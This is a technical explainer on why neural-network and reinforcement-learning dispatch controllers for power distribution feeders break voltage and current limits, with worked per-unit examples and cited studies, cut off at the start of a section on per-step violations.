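# Infeasible dispatch from learned controllers in power distribution: how limit violations arise and how to find them before deployment

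## Distribution feeders, their limits and the controllers trained to run them

Power distribution is the last stage of electricity supply, in which medium- and low-voltage lines carry power from substations to homes and businesses. For most of the network's history, power flowed one way, and engineers sized the lines for the heaviest load they expected. Rooftop solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles have changed that. A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small generator, battery or controllable load on the network. A dispatch is the set of power outputs assigned to all the controllable devices for the next interval, often a few minutes.

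A learned controller is a neural network that outputs a dispatch. Once trained on many combinations of load and sunshine, it does so in about a millisecond. A dispatch is feasible if it meets every limit on the devices and the power network. Engineers check this with a power flow, which calculates all voltages and currents from the given outputs and loads. An ordinary neural network does not guarantee a feasible dispatch. On a real feeder, an infeasible one can damage customers' appliances, overheat a line or make solar plants disconnect.

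### Why solar output raises voltage

A feeder is a distribution line with its branches, supplied from one substation. It is usually radial, meaning that a single path joins each customer to the substation. Voltage drops as current flows along the line, so on a feeder with only loads it falls steadily towards the far end. American design practice allots the whole permitted range to this drop and makes no allowance for a rise. The Rural Utilities Service's *Voltage Levels on Rural Electric Distribution Systems* (2012), a US government guideline, allows a drop of 8 V along the main line, on a 120 V base, and another 4 V across the last transformer and the customer's service wires. Together these take a customer from the top of the normal range, 126 V, to the bottom, 114 V.

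Solar plants can cause overvoltage. On a sunny day with little demand nearby, surplus power flows back towards the substation, and voltage rises along the feeder towards the plant. Espinosa Del Pozo, Hernández and Badesa (2026), in *Least-Cost Overvoltage Control in PV-Rich Distribution Networks via Unbalanced Optimal Power Flow*, approximate the rise as (PR + QX)/U, where R and X are the resistance and reactance between the plant and the transformer and U is the supply voltage. P is the active power the plant injects, which does useful work. Q is the reactive power, which oscillates between source and network; a plant can inject it to raise voltage or absorb it to lower voltage. In low-voltage networks R is much larger than X, so active power has the stronger effect.

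A feeder with one line is enough to show the arithmetic. Engineers state its quantities in per unit (pu), each divided by its nominal or base value, so that 1.05 pu is a voltage 5% above nominal. Let the line have r = x = 0.05 pu, with a substation at one end holding 1.00 pu and a solar plant at the other, where the voltage V must not exceed 1.05 pu. (On a 4.16 kV feeder with a power base of 1 MVA, 0.05 pu is about 0.87 ohms and 1 pu of active power is 1 MW.) To a good approximation,

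V² = 1 + 2(rP + xQ).

With Q = 0, the voltage limit gives 1.1025 = 1 + 0.1P, so the plant may inject at most 1.025 pu. This maximum depends heavily on the substation voltage. The Rural Utilities Service recommends 122 to 126 V at a regulated substation, which is sensible when voltage only falls along the line. Holding the substation at 1.03 pu, inside that range, cuts the maximum solar output to 0.416 pu.

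On most feeders today, nobody computes a dispatch for small solar plants. Most household inverters, the electronics that connect panels to the grid, inject all the active power they can and no reactive power, because owners usually earn money only from energy. The utility manages voltage with its own equipment, such as regulating transformers at the substation and along the line. Some inverters also adjust their output to the voltage at their own terminals. This local control needs no communication, but neighbouring devices may counteract each other. Under central control, the distribution system operator sends each inverter instructions based on the state of the whole network, which requires communication links and calculations fast enough to keep up with changes in the network. Learned controllers are mostly proposed for central control.

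### Device limits and network limits

A controller directly chooses some quantities, called setpoints, such as an inverter's active and reactive power. Physics then determines the state variables, such as the voltage at each node and the current in each line.

Device limits apply to setpoints. An inverter with rating S must satisfy P² + Q² ≤ S², and it cannot deliver more active power than the sunlight provides. A battery has a maximum charging and discharging power and a finite store of energy, so one that holds 0.4 MWh cannot deliver 0.5 MW for an hour. The setpoints a battery can follow therefore depend on its earlier dispatch. A controller can meet inverter limits by construction, because they involve only the device itself. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* with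 a clipping step that cuts each output back to its own range, scales a plant's phases down together if their total exceeds the available solar power, and trims the reactive power to fit the rating.

Network limits apply to state variables. They set a voltage band at every node, a maximum current for every line and transformer, and a capacity for the substation. Inspecting a single device cannot show whether a dispatch meets these limits, because every device on the feeder affects the same voltages and currents.

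The one-line feeder shows how the two groups interact. Suppose its plant has an inverter rated at 1.2 pu and enough sun to use all of it. The setpoint P = 1.2, Q = 0 respects the inverter's rating but raises the voltage to about 1.058 pu by the simplified formula, which is too high. Cutting P to 1.025 corrects the voltage but wastes 15% of the available solar power. Absorbing reactive power wastes less. The setpoint P = 1.18, Q = −0.17 is within the inverter's rating and gives 1.049 pu. But the line then carries about 1.14 pu of current, against 0.98 pu in the curtailed case, so it would be overloaded if its rating were 1.1 pu.

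The conventional way to balance all this is optimal power flow (OPF), an optimisation that searches for the cheapest dispatch within every limit. In a simulation of an 18-node low-voltage feeder by Espinosa Del Pozo and colleagues, an OPF that could use reactive power wasted up to 40% less solar energy than one that could only curtail. Gains like this are the reason to coordinate inverters.

### The voltage standards

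In the United States, the ANSI C84.1 standard sets two ranges for service voltage, the voltage at the point where the utility's system meets the customer's. Utilities should design and operate their systems so that most service voltages fall within Range A. Range B covers wider excursions that are unavoidable in practice, which utilities must limit in extent, frequency and duration and correct within a reasonable time. The Rural Utilities Service quotes these rules from the 2011 edition. The current edition is C84.1-2020, which ANSI (2020) lists as reaffirmed in 2025. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States, gives the same figures for 120 V service in its *Engineering Handbook* (2024), along with narrower ones for medium voltage.

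Europe uses EN 50160, which assesses ten-minute averages of voltage over a week. The figures below come from a summary of the 2010 edition by the Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER, 2016). CENELEC's *Voltage characteristics of electricity supplied by public electricity networks* (2022) is a newer edition, and its list of significant changes includes none to these voltage bands. BSI, the British standards body, describes the 2024 amendment as concerning harmonics, which are distortions of the voltage waveform.

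| Standard | Voltage level | Band (pu) | How strictly it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI C84.1, Range A | 120 V service | 0.950–1.050 | Most service voltages; excursions infrequent |
| ANSI C84.1, Range A | 2.4–34.5 kV | 0.975–1.050 | As above |
| ANSI C84.1, Range B | 120 V service | 0.917–1.058 | Limited in extent, frequency and duration |
| ANSI C84.1, Range B | 2.4–34.5 kV | 0.950–1.058 | As above |
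| EN 50160 | Low voltage | 0.90–1.10 | 95% of ten-minute averages in a week |
| EN 50160 | Low voltage | 0.85–1.10 | All ten-minute averages |
| EN 50160 | Medium voltage | 0.90–1.10 | 99% of averages below the top, 99% above the bottom |
| EN 50160 | Medium voltage | 0.85–1.15 | All ten-minute averages |

Many operators keep voltages within a tighter range, 3% either side of nominal, so that inverters do not disconnect, according to Espinosa Del Pozo and colleagues. *Impact and Integration of Mini Photovoltaic Systems on Electric Power Distribution Grids* (2024) reports that a separate German rule, VDE-AR-N 4105, caps at 3% the voltage rise that generators may cause on low-voltage grids.

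Whether a controller counts as feasible depends heavily on the voltage limit applied, so a claim of feasibility means little unless the reader knows which limit its developers used. The simplified formula shows that the one-line feeder can accept 0.61 pu of solar power under a 3% cap on voltage rise, 1.025 pu under the top of Range A and 2.1 pu under the European 1.10 pu ceiling. Research on dispatch also tends to replace the statistical rules with a hard band that every case must satisfy, commonly ±5%.

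### Power flow on a radial feeder

The simplified voltage formula is a shortened version of the DistFlow equations, the standard power flow model for radial feeders. Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, use them as the grid model for a learned controller. For a line from node i to node j, with i nearer the substation, they are:

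Pᵢⱼ = pⱼ + Σₖ Pⱼₖ + rᵢⱼℓᵢⱼ

Qᵢⱼ = qⱼ + Σₖ Qⱼₖ + xᵢⱼℓᵢⱼ

vⱼ = vᵢ − 2(rᵢⱼPᵢⱼ + xᵢⱼQᵢⱼ) + (rᵢⱼ² + xᵢⱼ²)ℓᵢⱼ

ℓᵢⱼvᵢ = Pᵢⱼ² + Qᵢⱼ²

Pᵢⱼ and Qᵢⱼ are the active and reactive power that enter the line at node i, positive when they flow away from the substation. pⱼ and qⱼ are the net active and reactive consumption at node j, load minus generation, so a solar plant makes pⱼ negative. rᵢⱼ and xᵢⱼ are the line's resistance and reactance, vᵢ is the squared voltage at node i, and ℓᵢⱼ is the squared current in the line. The sum over k covers the lines that continue from j away from the substation.

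In the first two equations, the power entering a line equals the sum of what node j consumes, what continues downstream and what the line loses. The third equation gives the change in voltage along the line, and the fourth relates current to power and voltage. A feeder with n lines has 4n equations and 4n unknowns once the substation voltage and the net consumption at every node are known. The equations leave out voltage angles, but on a tree-shaped network they have exactly the same operating points as the full equations, as *Error Accumulation using Linearized Models for Aggregating Flexibility in Distribution Systems* (2025) explains.

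For the one-line feeder, let P and Q again stand for the plant's injection, so that p = −P and q = −Q. Substituting into the first three equations gives

V² = 1 + 2(rP + xQ) − (r² + x²)(P² + Q²)/V².

The last term comes from the losses. With Q = 0 and V = 1.05, the largest permitted P is about 1.078 pu, compared with 1.025 pu from the simplified formula. At 1.025 pu the true voltage is only 1.048. The simplified formula overestimates the voltage, so it is conservative at an upper limit.

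Dropping the loss term makes the model linear. *Real-time Decentralized and Robust Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (2016) gives the usual justification that losses are small compared with the flows, because per-unit line impedances are much smaller than 1 and voltages stay close to 1. In the linear model, the effect of one plant on the voltage at another node is proportional to the impedance of the path they share back to the substation. A plant at the far end of a long line therefore raises the voltage at every node along that line.

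The safety margin disappears at a lower voltage limit. If the far end of the one-line feeder consumes 0.975 pu of active power, the simplified formula puts the voltage exactly at 0.95 pu, while the true value is about 0.947 pu. Current limits are a worse problem because the linear model has no current variable to constrain. *Power Distribution Network Reconfiguration for Distributed Generation Maximization* (2024) optimised a 33-bus network with the linear equations and found severe violations of the current limits. A full power flow afterwards gave voltages very different from the optimiser's. In a more extreme case, the power flow did not converge.

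### Feeders with three unequal phases

DistFlow describes a balanced feeder, in which the three phases carry equal power and one can represent all three. Distribution feeders are seldom balanced, because households and rooftop solar plants usually connect to a single phase and the conductors are not arranged symmetrically. Each line then needs a 3×3 impedance matrix, whose off-diagonal entries describe the voltage that current in one phase induces in another. *Three-phase model of unbalanced distribution networks with DERs* (Perna, Lillo and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve variables per node, four for each phase: active power, reactive power and the two components of the voltage.

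*A Linearized Power Flow Model for Optimization in Unbalanced Distribution Systems* (Sankur, Dobbe and colleagues, 2016) gives a linear model of how the phases affect one another. Each unit of active power drawn on a phase lowers that phase's squared voltage by 2r, as before. Each unit drawn on one neighbouring phase changes it by r − √3x, and each unit drawn on the other changes it by r + √3x, where r and x are now the mutual resistance and reactance. When √3x is larger than r, load on one neighbour pulls the voltage down and load on the other pushes it up. Solar output has the opposite effects. Moving a plant from one phase to another can therefore turn a harmless dispatch into a violation on a phase the plant is not connected to.

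Perna and colleagues simulated a 4.16 kV feeder derived from the IEEE 13-node test feeder, a small public benchmark. With no generation, the voltage on phase b rose slightly between two nodes near the far end, from 0.9620 to 0.9624 pu, because of coupling between the phases. They then added a solar-type source that injected 800 kW on each phase. On the line leaving the substation, phase a carried 156 kW outwards, while phase b sent 22 kW back and phase c sent back 106 kW. These flows add up to 27 kW, so a balanced model would show the line carrying almost no power.

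Voltage violations can likewise occur on a single phase. When Sankur and colleagues raised the loads on the 13-node feeder by a quarter, phase c fell below the 0.95 pu floor. The standards also limit voltage imbalance between phases. The Rural Utilities Service asks utilities to keep it within 3% under no-load conditions, and EN 50160 limits its own measure of imbalance to 2% for 95% of ten-minute averages in a week. Results from balanced feeder models, including Zhu and colleagues', cover neither single-phase violations nor imbalance.

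### Four kinds of learned controller

The simplest design to check is a setpoint predictor. The neural network receives the loads and the available solar power and returns only setpoints, and a power flow then calculates the voltages and currents. Zhu and colleagues built one for a 33-bus feeder with 7 solar plants and a 129-bus feeder with 28. They trained it to imitate a conventional solver's dispatches, with a penalty for voltage and current violations, an approach called penalty training. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs without solved examples. Their network also receives the positions of the feeder's switches, since opening or closing a switch reroutes the power. Its raw setpoints go through the clipping step and then a power flow, and training lowers the resulting operating cost plus a penalty for violations. They tested it on unbalanced IEEE feeders of 13 to 8,500 nodes.

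A full-state predictor returns the voltages as well as the setpoints. It is even faster because it can skip the power flow, but its predicted voltages may differ from those its setpoints would produce. Nguyen and colleagues trained one for comparison, with a penalty on violations of the power flow equations, and it failed to converge on any feeder they tried. They concluded that a power flow inside the training loop was essential in their setting. Their result comes from one implementation on multiphase feeders, so it does not show how full-state predictors perform on the balanced transmission grids where most earlier work took place.

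Other developers train a network to predict voltages from setpoints and loads, then use a solver to find the cheapest setpoints whose predicted voltages lie within limits. This approach is most attractive where a utility has measurements but no reliable record of its line impedances. *Data-Driven Power Flow for Radial Distribution Networks with Sparse Real-Time Data* (2026) pursues a related aim by building an equivalent of the DistFlow equations from recorded data. If the learned model is wrong at the point the solver picks, the dispatch can be infeasible even though it satisfies every limit in the model.

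A reinforcement-learning policy learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It proposes a dispatch, receives a reward that rises with savings and falls with violations, and adjusts. This method suits batteries because the policy can learn to hold energy back for the evening. Espinosa Del Pozo and colleagues list an early example, from 2022, that reduced overvoltage by curtailing solar output.

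All four designs are meant to compute a dispatch faster, though a design that learns a grid model still has to run a solver. Speed matters because clouds can change solar output within minutes or less, and an operator may want to compare many combinations of load, sunshine and switch positions before acting. Zhu and colleagues measured about 1.1 milliseconds per dispatch on the 33-bus feeder and 1.2 on the 129-bus one. Nguyen and colleagues' controller, including a step that repairs violations, ran 780 and 1,121 times faster than IPOPT, a widely used general-purpose solver, on their two largest feeders. Part of that speedup probably comes from hardware, since the neural network had a data-centre GPU and IPOPT normally runs on a CPU. Even a much smaller speedup would let an operator recompute the dispatch every few seconds on a feeder with thousands of nodes.

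A fast network can still produce unusable dispatches. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on the 33-bus feeder, the simplest network, trained only to imitate the solver, was as fast as the others, but only 47.7% of its dispatches were feasible.

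## Why trained dispatch models break limits

Zhu and colleagues report that an imitation-trained network came within 0.08% of the solver's objective on average but kept every limit in only 47.7% of cases. This can happen because training brings a network's output close to a good dispatch, and a nearby point may lie outside the limits. In *QCQP-Net*, Zeng, Kim and colleagues (2024) made the same observation about early models for transmission grids. Small errors become violations in several ways, which call for different remedies.

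### The cheapest dispatch sits on a limit

Solar energy costs almost nothing once the panels are installed, so an optimisation that minimises cost or curtailment raises solar output until it uses all the available sunlight or reaches a limit. On the one-line feeder, with no reactive power and plenty of sun, output reaches the voltage limit at P = 1.078 pu by the full DistFlow equations, so the best dispatch lies exactly on the edge of the feasible region.

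Suppose a trained network predicts a setpoint that puts the voltage exactly at its 1.05 pu limit, and its error averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 pu, which is under 1% of the output. Half the errors are positive, and every positive error pushes the voltage above the limit, so half the dispatches are infeasible. A network ten times more accurate would violate the limit just as often, but by smaller amounts. Even the first network's violations are small, because an error of 0.01 pu in power moves the voltage by about 0.0004 pu, or 0.05 V on a 120 V base. A controller with a 50% feasibility rate may therefore be nearly right every time or badly wrong half the time.

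The obvious remedy is a margin. Lowering the network's target by 0.02 pu, to 1.058 pu, reduces the violation rate to 2.3%, because only an error of more than two standard deviations then causes a violation. The margin wastes about 2% of the energy. With a margin, better accuracy helps, because a network with half the error needs only half the margin for the same violation rate.

A margin sized for random scatter does not cover systematic errors, and the shape of the optimal dispatch makes such errors more likely. On the one-line feeder, the best output rises with the available sunshine up to 1.078 pu and then stays flat. *Optimal Power Flow Based on Physical-Model-Integrated Neural Network with Worth-Learning Data Generation* (2023) describes the same structure on a three-bus example, where each combination of binding limits gives the optimal dispatch its own formula. A large grid has an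 enormous number of such pieces. A network trained on few cases near a corner, where two pieces meet, may put the corner in the wrong place. If it levels off at 1.10 pu instead of 1.078, it breaks the limit on every very sunny day, and a margin of 0.02 pu is slightly too small to prevent this.

### Many limits at once

Several limits can bind in the same interval on a real feeder. Suppose ten do, and the controller stays within each one 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it stays within all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. To stay within all ten 90% of the time, it must stay within each one 98.95% of the time. If the errors are also normally distributed, the margin needed on each limit rises from 1.28 standard deviations to 2.31. With a hundred binding limits, it rises to 3.07.

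Errors on a feeder are seldom independent. Two neighbouring nodes share most of their path to the substation, so a dispatch that pushes the voltage too high at one probably does the same at the other. If all ten errors were perfectly correlated, the controller would keep all ten limits 90% of the time. Positively correlated errors give a figure between 35%, the result for independent errors, and 90%. A tester can find it only by counting the dispatches in which every limit holds.

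Zhu and colleagues' imitation-trained network had a lower feasibility rate on their 129-bus feeder (8.8%) than on their 33-bus feeder. The larger feeder has four times as many solar plants, but it is presumably also harder to learn.

### Averages of equally good answers

Two car chargers share a feeder with room for 0.3 pu of charging. Each charger is either off or draws at least 0.3 pu, since charging equipment commonly has a minimum power. The best dispatch runs either charger alone. A solver that produces training labels will return (0.3, 0) for some examples and (0, 0.3) for others, perhaps depending on its starting point.

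A network trained to minimise squared error on an even mixture of these labels predicts their mean, (0.15, 0.15). The expected squared error of this prediction is 0.045, compared with 0.09 for either correct answer, so minimising the error produces a dispatch that neither charger can execute. Rounding does not fix this. If both chargers are rounded up, they draw twice the load the feeder has room for, and if both are rounded down, no car charges.

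*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) points out that the same loads may have several optimal dispatches, while a neural network returns only one. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried to address this in *DeepOPF-AL* by giving the network the solver's starting point as an extra input, so that each input had a single correct output. This noticeably improved costs on IEEE test cases but made training more complex.

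Averaging between optimal dispatches probably matters less on feeders than on meshed transmission grids. *DeepOPF* (2020) notes that the optimum is usually unique on tree-shaped distribution networks, and proves that a unique optimum changes continuously with the load. Averaging is also harmless where the average of two feasible dispatches is feasible too. For example, a battery that could charge in either of two equally cheap hours can just as well charge at half power in both. Averaging can break limits where the feasible set has gaps, such as a charger's forbidden range between off and minimum power. Zhu and colleagues add that the feasible set of the power flow equations also often has holes.

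A network trained directly on the objective has no labels to average. Nguyen, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems*, trained one on unbalanced feeders of 123, 240 and 906 buses. On the 123-bus feeder, IPOPT's solutions drew almost no reactive power from the substation in about 30% of cases, while the network spread those cases over nearby values. The network's objective was still only 0.32% worse on average, so quite different dispatches evidently often have nearly the same objective value on this feeder.

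### What a violation penalty buys

Penalty training is the most common response to infeasible output. *Predicting AC Optimal Power Flows* (2019), an early example, measured how far predicted voltages, angle differences and line flows exceeded their bounds and used these amounts in training. Zhu and colleagues' version adds the squared distance from the solver's dispatch to the total voltage excess and the total current excess, with a separate weight on each excess.

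The one-line feeder shows what the weight does. Let the network aim a margin m below the limit, with the same random error as before. Each unit of lost output costs 1 and each unit of power above the limit costs w. A slightly larger margin loses that much output for certain, and saves w times as much whenever the dispatch is over the limit. The total cost is lowest where the two balance, which happens when

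probability of a violation = 1/w.

A weight of 10 therefore leaves 10% of dispatches infeasible. A weight of 44 gives the margin of 0.02 pu and the 2.3% rate found above. A weight of 1,000 lowers the rate to 0.1% but wastes 2.9% of the energy, and no finite weight brings the rate to zero. If the network had no error, any weight above 1 would put its output exactly on the limit, so the remaining violations come entirely from the error. Some developers square the excess, which barely penalizes small violations.

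In practice, the penalty weights also affect how well the network learns. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) states that results depend strongly on the penalty coefficients and that feasibility is not guaranteed. Penalizing voltages also requires a power flow calculation, and Zeng and colleagues point out that the equations may have no solution for the setpoints a half-trained network produces, in which case training stalls. They relaxed the equations so that a solution always existed, while Zhu and colleagues first trained without penalties to get past the worst setpoints. Their finished network was feasible in 87.2% of cases on the smaller feeder and 69.4% on the larger one, with optimality gaps of 1.7% and 3.2%.

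Nguyen and colleagues' soft-constrained study deliberately allows some limit violations. Its objective penalises exceeding voltage, current, angle and substation limits, which suits hours when no dispatch can meet them all. Device limits and the power flow equations must still be met. IPOPT minimised the same objective, so comparing its results with the trained model's separates violations that are worthwhile under the penalties from those the model adds. The figures below come from 2,000 test cases per feeder over a wide range of load and sunshine.

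| Feeder | Cases with a violation, IPOPT | Cases with a violation, network | Mean penalty, IPOPT | Mean penalty, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123-bus | 14.1% | 15.1% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 240-bus | 88.2% | 92.9% | 6.72 | 6.86 |
| 906-bus | 5.7% | 6.3% | 11.19 | 11.82 |

Most of the network's violations occur in cases where the solver also accepts one. Cases where only the network broke a limit account for 3%, 13% and 6% of its excess penalty on the three feeders. The rest comes from cases where both broke a limit and the network's violations were somewhat larger. Voltage violations cause most of the penalties, current violations cause a smaller part, and the other two limits cause none. Raw violation counts can mislead. On the 240-bus feeder, the network broke a limit in 92.9% of cases but was hardly worse than a conventional solver given the same prices. A tester who sees such a figure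 should use a solver that treats the limits as strict to find out how many of the cases have a feasible dispatch.

### Voltages that do not match the power

Suppose a full-state predictor returns P = 1.12 pu and V = 1.045 pu for the one-line feeder. The predicted voltage looks safe, but it corresponds to an injection of 0.963 pu, which is 0.157 pu less than the predicted power, or 157 kW on the 1 MVA base. When the plant follows its 1.12 pu setpoint, the actual voltage rises to 1.052 pu.

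Averages across a network can hide such mismatches. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on transmission test systems of 57 to 793 buses. The setpoint predictor, followed by a power flow, served every load exactly. On the 793-bus system, the ordinary version of the voltage predictor matched total active demand to 99.2%, but demand at individual buses only to 89.5% on average. The total matched more closely because surpluses at some buses cancelled shortfalls at others. The voltage predictor was about 60,000 times faster than the conventional solver, while the setpoint predictor with its power flow was 140 times faster.

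A trained model's worst errors can be far larger than its average errors. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Arowolo and Cremer (2025) trained several full-state networks on transmission systems of up to 2,000 buses. On the largest system, with their most varied data, a convolutional network came within 0.02% of the optimal cost. Its active power balance was off by 0.0057 pu on average and by 114 pu at worst, and its worst line overload was 37.7 pu.

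Low-impedance lines explain part of this. The current in a line equals the voltage difference between its ends multiplied by the line's admittance, the inverse of its impedance, so any error in that difference is multiplied by the same factor. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) derive this for branch power in *Scale-Adaptive Power Flow Analysis with Local Topology Slicing and Multi-Task Graph Learning*. They find that components such as bus-tie switches and three-winding transformers have admittances of 1,000 to 10,000 pu in a real grid model. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, a branch with a reactance of 0.0002 pu turns a voltage error of 0.01 pu into a current error of about 50 pu.

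Distribution feeders contain many short lines, where a small voltage error can produce a large current error. On the 4.16 kV feeder of the running example, 50 metres of cable at 0.3 ohms per kilometre has an impedance of about 0.0009 pu. An error of 0.001 pu in the voltage difference across it gives a current error of about 1.15 pu, more than the solar plant's whole output. Li and colleagues note that this problem does not show up on standard benchmark grids because their impedances are idealised. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) adds that studies which report only average flow errors overlook these branches.

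The pattern of the voltage errors matters as much as their size. Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, tested four neural power flow models on a 2,224-bus model of Great Britain's network. They corrected each model for its average bias and compared it with a baseline that always gives each bus its average voltage. Two of the four models predicted voltages more accurately than the baseline but had larger power-balance errors. Kim and colleagues then separated errors that follow the patterns of variation in the training solutions from errors that do not. In the median comparison, errors outside those patterns disturbed the power balance about 1,563 times as much as errors of the same size within them. This is probably because neighbouring voltages normally move together, which barely changes the current between them, while an error that moves them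 apart changes it a lot. Filtering out the errors outside those patterns cut the average imbalance by 38% to 69% but did not eliminate it.

For a feeder controller, the remedy is to discard the predicted voltages and run a power flow on the setpoints. This removes the inconsistency but does not improve poor setpoints. Nguyen and colleagues did this with the direct predictor in their soft-constrained study, and the predictor's objective was still 74% to 300% worse than IPOPT's over the wide range of conditions.

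### A solver working against a learned grid model

When a solver uses a learned grid model to choose a dispatch, it tends to pick one whose voltage the model underestimates, because that dispatch looks both cheap and safe, and to reject those whose voltage the model overestimates, because they look infeasible.

Suppose 20 cheap dispatches each exceed the upper voltage limit by 0.001 pu, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.001 pu. The model would wrongly accept each one 16% of the time, but a solver that searches all 20 would find at least one wrongly accepted dispatch 97% of the time. The model's average accuracy on random test cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy at the points a solver chooses.

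This problem arises wherever engineers optimise over learned models. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) describes optimisers that reach designs far from the training data, where predicted performance is excellent but real performance is poor. For power grids, *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) used an optimiser to search for inputs where a neural power flow model departs furthest from the true solution, and found large errors. The largest voltage errors were overestimates at points where the true voltage was fairly low. On a heavily loaded feeder, such an error would hide an undervoltage. A dispatch solver minimises cost rather than maximising model error, so it may not reach errors as large as those a deliberate search can find.

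*Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (Panagi, Spanias and Aristidou, 2026) tested this design on a realistic low-voltage network from a suburb in Cyprus. A 315 kVA transformer supplies three radial feeders with 146 nodes and 85 homes. In the simulation, half the homes have solar panels, and some have electric vehicles and heat pumps. The solver schedules these devices over a day in 15-minute steps to minimize cost under day-ahead electricity prices.

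Panagi and colleagues trained their neural networks on 30,000 simulated power flows that covered many levels of load, sunshine, car charging and heating. One neural network has 20 hidden neurons and predicts the voltage at every load bus. A smaller one has 5 and predicts only the lowest voltage on the grid. Each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the solver can represent the neural network exactly with one yes-or-no variable per neuron and time step. The solver can then find the best dispatch to within a 1% tolerance, but only for the learned model of the grid.

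The dispatch was checked with an AC power flow on a stressed day, with electric vehicles and heat pumps at 30% penetration. The power flow revealed four voltage violations with the larger network and three with the smaller one, mainly between 18:00 and 22:00, when demand is high. The lowest voltage stayed above 0.949 pu, less than 0.001 pu below the 0.95 pu floor. Over all buses, the larger network's root-mean-square voltage error was 0.0005 pu and its worst error was 0.0021 pu. Its root-mean-square error on the lowest voltage alone was 0.0010 pu. The smaller network's root-mean-square error was 0.0016 pu and its worst was 0.0042 pu, just under 1 V.

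Panagi and colleagues do not consider these violations critical, which seems fair for voltage. The error may be larger on the lowest voltage because the solver pushes towards points where the model is too optimistic, or because the ends of feeders are harder to predict. Setting the voltage floor in the optimisation to 0.952 pu would probably have removed the larger network's violations. The learned models leave out line and transformer limits. The transformer has about 3.7 kVA of capacity per home, so an evening of car charging and heating could overload it while every voltage stayed in range.

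The design is still attractive because it is fast. At the same penetration, the solver took 4.2 seconds with the larger network and 0.7 seconds with the smaller one, compared with 158 seconds for the full nonlinear optimisation.

### Too few bad examples to learn from

Panagi and colleagues had a model of the grid, so they could simulate as many stressed cases as they wanted. A utility without reliable line data would have to train on operating records, which contain very few limit violations. Song, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Constraint Learning-based Optimal Power Dispatch for Active Distribution Networks*, reproduced this situation on a 33-bus feeder with 16 renewable generators. Their simulated history held 9,900 feasible operating points and 100 infeasible ones. They trained a small network to classify points as feasible or infeasible, then used a solver to find the cheapest dispatch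 that the network classified as feasible.

The classifier learned to label every case feasible. These labels were correct for 99% of test cases, but the classifier was useless as a constraint because it ruled out nothing. The resulting dispatches exceeded the already wide voltage band of 0.9 to 1.1 pu by up to 0.14 pu and the 6 pu line limit by up to 5.33 pu.

Song and colleagues first tried SMOTE, an established technique for unbalanced data that creates artificial infeasible points on the lines between real infeasible points that lie close together. The real points must be close because a point halfway between an overvoltage and an undervoltage may be feasible. With the artificial points added, the classifier identified about nine in ten infeasible test points. But the solver could still reach regions with no data, and the worst line overload remained 1.84 pu. They then added a trust region,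 which confines the use of renewable output to combinations similar to those in the feasible records. The worst violations fell to 0.01 pu of voltage and 0.43 pu of line flow.

The trust region added little to the cost of dispatch in tests. In the three scenarios with the least renewable power, where the true optimum could be computed, the dispatch was 0.26% more expensive than the cheapest possible one in one cited comparison. But the trust region ties the controller to past practice, so a utility that has always curtailed heavily would have few records of the higher solar output it wants to allow.

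Controllers that imitate a solver have a related gap in their training data. When no dispatch can meet every limit, the solver returns no solution to imitate, and developers generally drop the case. The network then never trains on the hours when the feeder is under most strain. Nguyen and colleagues can keep these cases because their training method needs no solved examples. However, the method needs a grid model, which the utilities in Song and colleagues' setting do not have.

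## Why controllers trained by reinforcement learning break limits over time

Most of the controllers described so far choose a dispatch for one interval, and a single power flow shows whether that dispatch is feasible. A reinforcement-learning controller acts repeatedly on a feeder that its own earlier actions have changed. If it drains a battery at six o'clock, the battery is still empty at eight. Some violations therefore appear only after many steps that each looked harmless.

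### How a policy learns to control voltage

Training consists of episodes, usually one simulated day each. At each step the policy receives an observation of the feeder and returns an action. The simulator applies the action, runs a power flow and returns a reward and the next observation. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over the episode. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

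Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, formulate voltage regulation as a reinforcement learning problem on a modified IEEE 13-node feeder with solar plants, batteries and capacitor banks, which supply reactive power when switched on. The observation contains the voltage on every phase, the capacitor switch positions, each battery's charge and output, and the load profile. The action switches the capacitors and sets each battery's active and reactive power. The reward falls with line losses, capacitor switching, excessive battery discharge, and any gap between a battery's charge at the end of the day and its target. A separate violation cost adds up how far the voltages lie outside 0.95–1.05 pu.

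Developers can simply subtract this cost from the reward with a fixed weight, as in penalty training. The alternative is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected total violation cost below an allowance. A Lagrange multiplier λ then replaces the fixed weight, and training updates it repeatedly:

λ ← λ + η (average violation cost − allowance),

where η sets the speed of adjustment and λ stays between zero and a cap. Violations become more expensive while the average cost exceeds the allowance, and cheaper once it falls below.

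### Why a limit on the total permits violations at single steps

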